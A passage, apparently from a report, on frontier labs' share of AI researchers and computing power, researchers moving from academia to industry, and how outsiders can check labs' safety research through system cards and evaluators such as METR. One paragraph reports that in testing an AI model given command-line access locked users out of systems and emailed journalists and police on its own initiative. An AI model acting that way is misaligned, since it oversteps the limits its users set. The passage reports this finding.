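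The second assumption is false, because the labs sell access to their agents, and researchers everywhere use them. If outsiders used agents as heavily as the labs do, the share would go back to 4%. So agents give the labs an advantage over everyone else only to the extent that the labs have better models or can afford to run more agents.

Agents also change which people a lab needs. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that its managers put more weight on independence and judgement and less on technical expertise in a particular field. People's attention has become the scarce resource. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff now build tools to monitor the agents, work that Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". A lab's headcount therefore still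 limits how much work it can direct and check, even if it no longer limits how much code the lab can write.

How much agents speed up research is uncertain. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began keeping track in January 2025. But the company's computing power also grew a great deal over that period, so agents can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will delay the rest. Its count of "researchers" also includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, which makes the per-researcher figures harder to interpret.

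In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, it will be even harder to judge how much research OpenAI can do from the number of people in its research organisation, and easier to judge from the computing power available to run such systems.

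### Computing power

Frontier labs have a much larger share of the world's AI computing power than of its AI researchers, though probably less than half of the computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five labs were using in December 2025. It converts the amounts into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, so that different chips can be added together.

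| Lab | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The world total is less certain, because companies need time to install the chips they buy. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. The five labs' share would then be 38% or 51%. Josh You thought a share below half was more likely.

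The rest of the computing power goes to smaller developers, to companies running open-weight models and to other kinds of AI. Meta, for instance, uses much of its computing power to choose the posts and advertisements shown on Instagram. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but roughly half of that went to its cloud business, and other products used some of the remainder. A parent company's chip count therefore overstates the computing power its lab can use, much as a company's headcount overstates its research staff.

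The labs' 38% share of the computing power is still more than nine times their 4% share of researchers. If all 20,900 people in Zeki's count worked at these five labs, each would have the equivalent of about 290 H100s. Some of them work at other companies, so the true figure is higher, unless Zeki missed many of the labs' staff. Dividing the remaining computing power among the rest of the 523,000 authors and inventors gives the equivalent of about 20 H100s each, and most of that power isn't available for research.

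The labs can't use all their computing power for research, since they also have to serve customers. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025. It is not known whether the other four labs did the same, but if they did, research and training at the five labs would have taken about 19% of the world's total.

This share is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them and grow fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five, though chip makers and investors would have to keep up an extraordinary pace. Epoch AI's later spending figures also suggest the share will grow, with Anthropic's spending rising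 about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion on personnel, including a large amount in shares. Both figures cover the whole company, not just research.

Computing power is also easier to redirect than people. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the following week, the computing power for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers shifted computing power equal to about 85% of the drop to other models. A staff count would have shown no change that week, although much of the research had moved to different models.

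The gap in computing power now affects outside researchers' labour as well as their experiments, because it determines how many agents they can run. At list prices, a university team of ten would pay $6,000 a day, or about $1.5 million over 250 working days, to match the median OpenAI researcher's use in August. It would also have to wait for each new model to go on sale. If Willison guessed correctly, OpenAI's researchers were already using Astra in late July, while the company was still preparing its broad release in September.

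## What happens to researchers' output when they join a company

A company can reduce how much AI research is published without blocking or delaying any papers. If it hires a university researcher who would have published two papers a year and assigns her to a product instead, those papers are never written. Outsiders can partly measure this effect because a researcher's output before the move is public.

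Following researchers from one paper to the next works badly here, because those who stop publishing when they join a company disappear from the data. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, solved this problem by following people through payroll records, which continue whether or not they publish.

### Following researchers through payroll records

The study matched authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large catalogue of papers, to people in confidential US Census Bureau files that cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs. The team could not rely on names alone because about 16% of authors in the catalogue have only an initial for a first or last name. They also checked that each person lived within 50 miles of the institution on the paper and had a job there within two years of the paper's publication. The resulting data cover the jobs, pay,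 papers and patents of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021.

Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Over the same period, its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. The employment and paper shares imply that the average academic wrote about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher in 2001 and about 4.5 times as many in 2019. If the ratio had stayed at 2.5, industry would have produced about 46% of the papers in 2019.

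Part of that widening gap probably comes from the definition of a researcher. Akcigit and colleagues count people as AI researchers from their first paper onwards if they have published more in AI than in any other field. Someone who wrote one paper as a student in 2005 and then took an ordinary software job still counts in 2019. Such people accumulate over time, mostly outside universities, and raise industry's share of researchers without adding any papers. The study also defines "industry" broadly, as every employer other than colleges, universities and a small group of business and computer training schools, so it includes hospitals and banks as well as Google.

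### The same people before and after a move

Following individuals avoids much of this problem. The study compares people who moved from a university to industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved between academic employers. It matches them by field, age and year, and measures how the gap between the two groups changed after the move. People who stayed at the same university would be a poor comparison group, because those who change jobs may differ from those who don't, for example in ambition or job satisfaction.

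The table converts the study's estimates into percentages. Each figure is a change relative to the people who moved within academia.

| Time since the move | Papers per year | Chance of publishing any paper that year | Patents per year | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the move | −25% | −13 points | +240% | +34% |
| One year | −49% | −29 points | +1,230% | +45% |
| Two years | −59% | −29 points | +640% | +57% |
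| Three years | −65% | −30 points | +530% | +63% |

Before moving to industry, researchers published an average of 2.09 papers a year. A 65% fall would leave them with about 0.7 a year. The losses from the year of the move through the third year after it add up to about four papers per person. The fall is gradual, probably because papers take time to appear, and some of those published in the first year or two describe work from the old job.

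After joining a company, some researchers stopped publishing and others published less. In a typical year before the move, about 65% of them published at least one paper. That share fell by 30 percentage points, to about 35%, which alone would reduce the number of papers by nearly half. The total fell by 65%, so those who still published must also have written about a third fewer papers each.

The 530% rise in patents is small in absolute terms. Movers started from 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years, and rose to about one every two and a half years. On average, they gained about a third of a patent a year and lost about 1.4 papers. The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from roughly double the old rate to 18 times it. The interval for papers is much narrower, from a 57% to a 71% fall. A patent does make a method public, but using it commercially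 requires the owner's permission.

### What the comparison leaves open

The largest uncertainty is why people moved. Some researchers may take a company job because they are tired of writing papers, and they would have published less even at a university. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' output was already diverging before the move, which rules out a slow decline that ended in departure, but not a sudden decision to do something else. Letting company staff publish could restore many of the papers if companies cause the fall, but would change little if people leave because they are finished with papers.

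The two groups also differed from the start. The people who moved within academia had published 3.39 papers a year, about 60% more than those who left. Those who left had also earned about 37% less, on the study's averages, so many of them were probably in junior posts. Comparing changes in output rather than levels reduces this problem, but a junior researcher whose academic career was stalling might have published less even without leaving. Those who moved between universities may also have gained more time or money for research. If their output rose after the move, the relative fall among those who left would be larger than the actual fall.

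Some movers will also have stopped doing research, and health care was a common destination for those over 45. The study can't distinguish a scientist whose company forbids publication from one who now manages a sales team, so the 65% figure can't simply be applied to research staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, who are still doing research whether or not they publish it.

Recent secrecy is unlikely to explain all of the steep fall in output, because every move in the comparison took place by 2018, when the leading companies still published much of their research. The restrictions that labs have introduced since 2023 may have made the fall steeper for people who join them now, but these data can't show it. The employment shares end in 2019, before ChatGPT, and the study covers only the United States.

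The study may also miss a growing part of the loss, because it compares only people who worked in academia for four years and then in industry for four. That excludes new graduates who go straight to a company, as most people with new AI PhDs do. *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* reports that about 42% of new American AI PhDs took academic jobs in 2011, but only 20% did in 2022. Graduates who start at a company have no academic career to compare with their later output, so nobody can say how many papers they would have written in academia.

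### Movers to the top technology firms

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied a narrower set of employers, more similar to the frontier labs. They followed 150,000 computer science researchers between 2005 and 2020 and found a large shift of AI talent towards top technology firms. They also compared authors whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the probability of moving to a top firm within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

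Recent success in publishing therefore makes researchers more likely to be hired by the top firms, where they will publish less. This is evidence against the worry that companies mainly attract people who are giving up on papers, at least at the top firms. It is consistent with the lower output of the movers in the payroll study, because that study's "industry" includes thousands of employers that don't care whether an applicant has a conference paper.

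Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce the public literature by about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in other areas of computer science. The AI loss is less than 0.5% of the roughly 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024. But researchers whom top firms want to hire write better papers than average. If all 1,000 would have appeared at the five leading conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied, they would equal about a fifth of those conferences' 4,695 papers in 2019. The loss to the best part of the literature is presumably between these two proportions. It may be smaller if universities fill the vacancies with people who publish as much, or if former colleagues write the papers anyway.

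### Whether the remaining papers are less original

In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) used the OpenAlex catalogue to study researchers who moved from universities to companies, and found that their later work tended to be less novel and have less impact. Novelty measures usually reward papers for combining ideas, topics or references that earlier papers rarely combined, and impact measures usually rely on citations. Both are rough, since a confused paper can score as novel and a useful improvement to a known method may score poorly.

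An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), matched researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who stayed in academia. The movers' citations rose at first and then declined. A move to a famous company may bring a researcher's work more attention for a while, or a larger budget may produce a few prominent papers before commercial work takes over. A study of only the first year or two could make moving to industry look good for a scientist's influence.

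The finding on novelty doesn't show whether researchers have fewer original ideas after joining a company or the company keeps those ideas secret, because catalogues contain only what companies publish. A researcher might have ten ideas at a company, two of them highly original. If the company keeps those two for its products and lets her publish the other eight, her published work becomes less novel even though her thinking hasn't. The same pattern would appear if the company had assigned her to routine work and she had no original ideas to withhold. Readers outside the company miss out on original ideas in both cases, but in the first the ideas still exist inside the company.

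Comparisons of whole teams give a less negative picture. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared papers and models from academic teams, industry teams and teams that included both. No type of team led on both novelty and impact. The study compared different people, not the same person before and after a move, so it doesn't refute the finding about movers. A company's team could do strong research even if a particular researcher became less original after joining it.

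Industry's papers may also make university research more original. *The field factor*, a 2026 study of science generally, found that fields in which industry contributes more to publishing tend to have more novel work, and that the link is strongest for papers written only by university authors. This may be because company papers give academics new problems and methods, in which case universities would lose a source of ideas when companies stop publishing. But the study reports an association, and companies may choose to publish in fields that already have many new ideas.

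### The pay gap

Pay is the most obvious reason to leave a university, and universities now find it very hard to match top industry pay. The table uses figures from Akcigit and colleagues to show the minimum pay, in 2015 dollars, of the best-paid 1% and 10% of AI researchers in each sector.

| Threshold | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 | Academia, 2001 | Academia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million | $301,000 | $392,000 |
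| Top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |

At the top 1% threshold, the gap grew roughly fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the corresponding gap for scientists in all fields grew by 75%. These figures understate what the best-paid people in AI companies receive, because the payroll records count shares only when they turn into wage income. They therefore miss unexercised options and any later rise in the value of the shares.

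Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a report that Meta offered one researcher, the co-founder of a start-up, $250 million over four years. That is more than twenty times the 2021 threshold for the top 1% in industry, even after adjusting for inflation. They argue that such offers are a misguided way to speed up science, since large teams produce the most important work. A commenter on Schneier's blog replied that football is a team sport too, and clubs still pay Cristiano Ronaldo a great deal because he makes the rest of the team better.

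Most people who leave a university are far below this level. The typical mover's pay rose 63%, which roughly closed the earlier gap with people who moved between universities. Many were presumably leaving a badly paid junior post for an ordinary salary. Universities might keep some of them by paying junior researchers better, which is one of Sanders and Schneier's recommendations.

Researchers will accept lower pay to be able to publish. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, as published on the blog Schneier on Security, cites research showing that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. Forbidding publication therefore means paying about 25% more, a small cost for a company that spends far more on computing than on staff. That premium is also well below what the average researcher gains in pay by moving to industry,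 so universities can't rely on the freedom to publish to keep people.

Age affects who leaves for industry at least as much as pay does. Around 2021, about 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry each year, compared with 1.1% of older ones. According to Schneier on Security, a model by Jurowetzki and colleagues implies that a highly cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. Universities therefore lose people who could have kept publishing for decades.

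From 2017, young researchers also moved more often to what Akcigit and colleagues call incumbents, firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The annual rate of these moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms stayed flat. They link the increase to the transformer, which favored companies with a lot of data and computing power. But Google, founded in 1998, would have passed the 20-year mark in about 2018, so part of the increase may come from one very large employer being reclassified as an incumbent. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as incumbents.

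### The professors who left in 2026

Well-known professors joined the labs in quick succession in 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported the departures in July, and Zhang's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarised its story in Chinese. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign went to Meta in July, and Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had joined Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply that year.

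There seems to be no official count of professors at AI companies. The Atlantic roughly counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. That is a tiny share of the labs' research staff, and small compared with the number of AI researchers leaving universities. Akcigit and colleagues' sample contains about 12,000 academic AI researchers around 2020, and 3.4% of them a year would be about 400 people, most of them young and unknown to the press.

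A professor's departure can reduce the number of papers more than a junior researcher's, though, because professors also supervise other people's work. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open-source model. Jain had been working on training small open models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Students can find another supervisor, but the new one may have different interests or no money for the project. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing, warned that losing such people to companies with closed models would weaken Western open-source AI against its Chinese competitors.

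Some researchers join labs for resources as well as money. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined DeepMind before this wave, said she needed the data, computing power and budget for research on the safety of frontier models, according to 爱范儿. Outside a lab, someone in her position might have worked on a different, smaller project, so the papers the public loses may be from that project rather than open versions of the lab research.

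Leave is meant to limit the damage by letting professors keep their university posts, learn how a frontier lab works and bring that knowledge back to their students. Gonzalez called this the ideal but expected most colleagues on sabbatical at AI labs to stay there. He said professors who had used industry's resources would find it very hard to go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment. His prediction fits the older payroll data, in which about 70% of the researchers who left academia remained in industry over the next five years. That figure covers all departures, however, and people who have kept a professorship can return much more easily than people who resigned.

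AI companies are now hiring academics from outside computer science too. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. In July, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. In September, Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said she worried about losing faculty to AI companies (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026). Two of her professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, were to be away that year.

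Unlike people hired to train models, the economists are employed partly to produce research for decision-makers in government and business, so they may publish almost as much as before. Tiku reports a concern that a company's backing can distort how they approach their subject, which counting papers would not reveal. Universities also supply many of the people who advise governments on AI, and Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

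It is too early to measure how much the 2026 departures have reduced published research. If these professors follow the pattern of researchers who joined companies earlier, papers from their university work will keep appearing through 2027, and the full drop in their publications will not be visible until about 2029.

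## Safety research inside the labs, and what outsiders can check

Outsiders have a stronger claim to see a lab's safety research than to see its training methods, because safety research is meant to prevent harm that could affect people who have never used the lab's products. The labs partly accept this, since OpenAI in its charter and Anthropic in its stated policy both favour sharing safety research.

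### How many safety researchers work in the labs

Technical safety research includes studying how a model arrives at its answers, training it to behave as intended and testing it for dangerous abilities. By one public tally, about 600 people worked on this full-time in September 2025, twice as many as in 2022. About 500 more worked on AI policy, governance and advocacy. The tally lists some 70 technical organisations and estimates the staff of each. Sorting them by type of employer gives these approximate shares:

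| Employer | Technical safety researchers, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 90 | 15% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Government bodies, mainly Britain's AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, small companies and independent researchers | 350 | 56% |

The figures for the labs are probably much too low. The tally's compiler estimated them partly from the labs' research agendas and published work, and acknowledged that the totals for Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be too low. Under this method, a lab that publishes less appears to employ fewer safety researchers.

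The university figure is probably too low as well. The tally counts 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18 and pointed out that many academics do safety work without calling it that. The tally also leaves out many Chinese groups and lists Apart Research twice.

A count that starts from the labs' own staff gives a very different result. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, made a rough estimate and concluded that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The total was 373 people at four labs, about 3.4% of their combined workforce. Putting these 373 in place of the tally's 90 gives the labs a much larger share of the field:

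373 ÷ (530 + 373) ≈ 41%

But Olson's figure may include people who write policy or deal with abusive users, whom the technical tally leaves out. Adding the roughly 470 policy and advocacy people outside the labs makes the comparison fairer and lowers the labs' share to 27%. Even the lowest of these estimates, 15%, is well above the labs' 4% share of all AI researchers, so what the labs decide to publish matters more in safety than in most of AI.

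The labs also differ widely in how many safety staff they have. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 and xAI two or three. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for the training programme MATS, describes xAI and DeepSeek as having basically no safety teams. The contractor was also startled that Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees, but seemed to have published only a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. Counting all 50 as safety researchers would add 8% to the number of technical safety researchers, but outsiders have no published work to help them judge whether to count them.

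MATS planned to publish the full results of that mapping later in 2026. Even with a better list, some difficulties in counting people will remain, because some hold posts at several organisations and others spend only part of their time on AI safety.

### Who writes the published papers

Most published safety research comes from outside the labs. Three leading AI conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted about 55,800 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classed 2,328 of them as safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, while the labs became more secretive.

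Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three labs contributed to at most a tenth of the safety papers, and DeepMind led only 42 of its 107. The labs' real contribution is larger, because they publish much of their safety work on their own websites without submitting it to a conference.

Chinese output is growing too. Concordia AI, which tracks AI safety in China, counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, which fits with DeepSeek's lack of a safety team.

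### What the labs keep to themselves

The labs certainly keep some safety research internal, but it is much harder to find out how much, or why. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Around the same time, a young safety researcher asked current and former lab employees about the practice and searched for the labs' written policies. The researcher ended up confident that labs hold back some safety work but far less sure why, and thought that ordinary reasons probably explained most of it. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next experiment, and many results are small improvements that would interest few people outside the lab.

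The employees' accounts varied by company and by team. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval had come to require more steps over the past few years, and that it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution. Jason Kwon told OpenAI's staff something similar after the dispute over economic research. But a former member of OpenAI's technical staff recalled that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI disbanded that team in 2024, so this may no longer be true of the company.

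One senior researcher at Anthropic said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though not everything was published. Another said in 2025 that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, and a bad experience may make someone more or less willing to talk. The accounts are enough to establish that unpublished work exists, but not to estimate how much.

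If labs leave results unpublished mainly for lack of time, they could release much more by hiring people to write them up, without changing any rule about secrecy. Until they do, a university team may spend a year repeating unpublished work, whether the lab hid it deliberately or never wrote it up.

Some of the labs' reasons for holding back findings apply only to safety research. A result may suggest that a product is dangerous, invite regulation or give a competitor a technique that customers value. Makers of self-driving cars have been reluctant to share crash data partly because it could help competitors.

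A lab can draw criticism for safety findings it publishes voluntarily. In 2025 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude 4 that when researchers gave the model command-line access and told it to take initiative, it would sometimes lock users out of systems or email journalists and the police about serious wrongdoing. Anthropic described this as concerning. Much of the press coverage treated the behaviour as peculiar to Claude, although other companies had not published comparable tests. Some readers thought the criticism was fair because they understood Anthropic to be presenting the behaviour as a feature. Whether or not it was fair, a manager at another lab could easily have concluded that it was safer not to publish such tests.

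### What company safety papers cover

The research that companies publish covers only some of the harms their products might cause. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using an OpenAI model, o3-mini, they classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, with 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

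They mainly distinguish research on a model before its release from research on what happens once people are using it. Company papers increasingly focused on the period before release, especially on training models to behave as intended and testing them. Academics had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and invented facts. Only 4% of company papers dealt with any of these subjects, compared with 6% of university papers, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Academics may avoid these subjects because they lack the data. Companies can see users' conversations, safety incident reports and internal test results,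 while outside researchers usually see only the model's replies to their own questions.

A keyword search will miss papers that study these harms under other names, and the study excludes system cards, where companies report on some of them. A count of papers also can't show whether a company neglects a subject or studies it privately. Strauss and colleagues suspect that both happen, since companies have economic reasons not to look for such problems and not to publicise them.

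The companies' choice of research topics matters more because other researchers cite their work so often. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted 1,527 generative AI papers from the companies and 3,578 from the universities. The companies' papers averaged about 78 citations each, compared with about 22 for the universities' papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

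They also found that OpenAlex, the catalogue Stanford HAI used to rank the most-cited AI publications, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect that company's research from its website. A study that relies on OpenAlex alone may wrongly conclude that a company doesn't publish its research when it publishes elsewhere.

### System cards and outside evaluators

A lab that doesn't publish its safety research may still describe its tests in a system card. Readers learn which dangers the lab looked for and what it says it found. They generally can't repeat the tests and have to trust the lab to include unwelcome results.

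Labs therefore invite outside evaluators to test models and add their own findings. METR, a nonprofit that does much of this work, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, focusing on the model's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. METR, which was not paid for the work, wrote the first draft of its summary for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR 2026).

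That summary is more independent than one Anthropic wrote alone would be, but less independent than many readers would assume from the words "external evaluation", because most of the underlying numbers came from Anthropic. METR explained this in a note at the top, so readers could give the findings less weight.

METR has worked under several different agreements. The table compares what it received in each case and who controlled publication.

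| Assessment | Unpublished material METR received | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Answers to a checklist of assurances, and records of the model's reasoning | METR redacted some of this material; the redactions did not affect its conclusions |
| Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, 2025 | An internal review and test data, both unredacted | METR could not publish Anthropic's checklist answers |
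| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, May 2026 | Access to internal models, and evidence on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies | Each company approved which private evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview | Anthropic could edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
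| The speed of AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | A private version of a risk report, and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact any private information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

An evaluator may need a company to confirm certain facts, such as how it trained a model, before relying on the company's argument that the model is safe. METR asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that METR expected its 2025 assessment to depend on (see the checklist in the first two rows), but could not publish the answers. Readers could therefore follow METR's reasoning but could not check some of the facts behind it.

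In the GPT-5 case, Lucas Sato of METR publicly listed the redactions, which covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He said none of them had changed the conclusions. For the four-company report in May 2026, METR also wrote a private report for each company, so each learned more about its own models than the public did.

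The redactions in the autumn of 2026 were much heavier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

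The subject probably explains much of the difference. An evaluator can often report whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice without describing how the company trained it. Evidence about how fast a lab's research is advancing, and why, is useful for copying the lab as well as for judging the danger. As evaluators start to study whether AI is beginning to automate AI research, more of their best evidence will be material that the labs consider trade secrets.

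Redaction does more harm here because the evidence is unclear. According to METR, much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted the material differently, but they cannot see it.

Evaluators with access can still contradict the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's "early warning threshold" for automated research. An outsider with only the redacted public version of the risk report would have had little basis for that judgement. The disagreement is also some evidence that Anthropic did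 not control METR's conclusions, even though it controlled much of the evidence.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, promptly set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

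Both companies were privately asking for more control than these promises suggested, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that published reports would reveal their trade secrets and that evaluators who had worked inside one lab would take its methods to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

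Such fears are reasonable, since few organisations have the expertise to do this work and the same evaluators are likely to visit several competitors. But banning evaluators from working at two labs at once would make it harder to compare companies by the same standard. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the labs, told Reuters that evaluators may need material the labs consider crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, and that this had led to arguments and redactions.

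The companies' positions were changing as the story came out. Stan reports in her summary of the investigation that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its agreements. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

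Some labs apparently already use a more permissive arrangement that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Reuters saw a contract stating this, though Stan doesn't name the labs. If the arrangement works in practice, it weakens the argument that a lab must approve the release of every confidential detail.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work inside the company. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not release everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material on the public's behalf and publish evidence and conclusions.

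Six METR employees received company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which facts fall into them. A category such as "training information" could cover a great deal, so Anthropic's power to classify facts may matter more than the agreed list of categories.

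Anthropic gave an assurance that experienced evaluators decide what to publish, but three weeks later METR described terms under which the company could redact any private information. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have meant that evaluators can choose their conclusions and publish anything that is not confidential. That freedom is real, but narrower than most people would understand from the company's reply.

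Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. It has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support this kind of evaluation, including by funding it.

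Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release and is now chief policy officer at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports. Without the weights, other researchers may be unable to check a result, even if the evaluator had complete editorial freedom.

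### Sharing between labs

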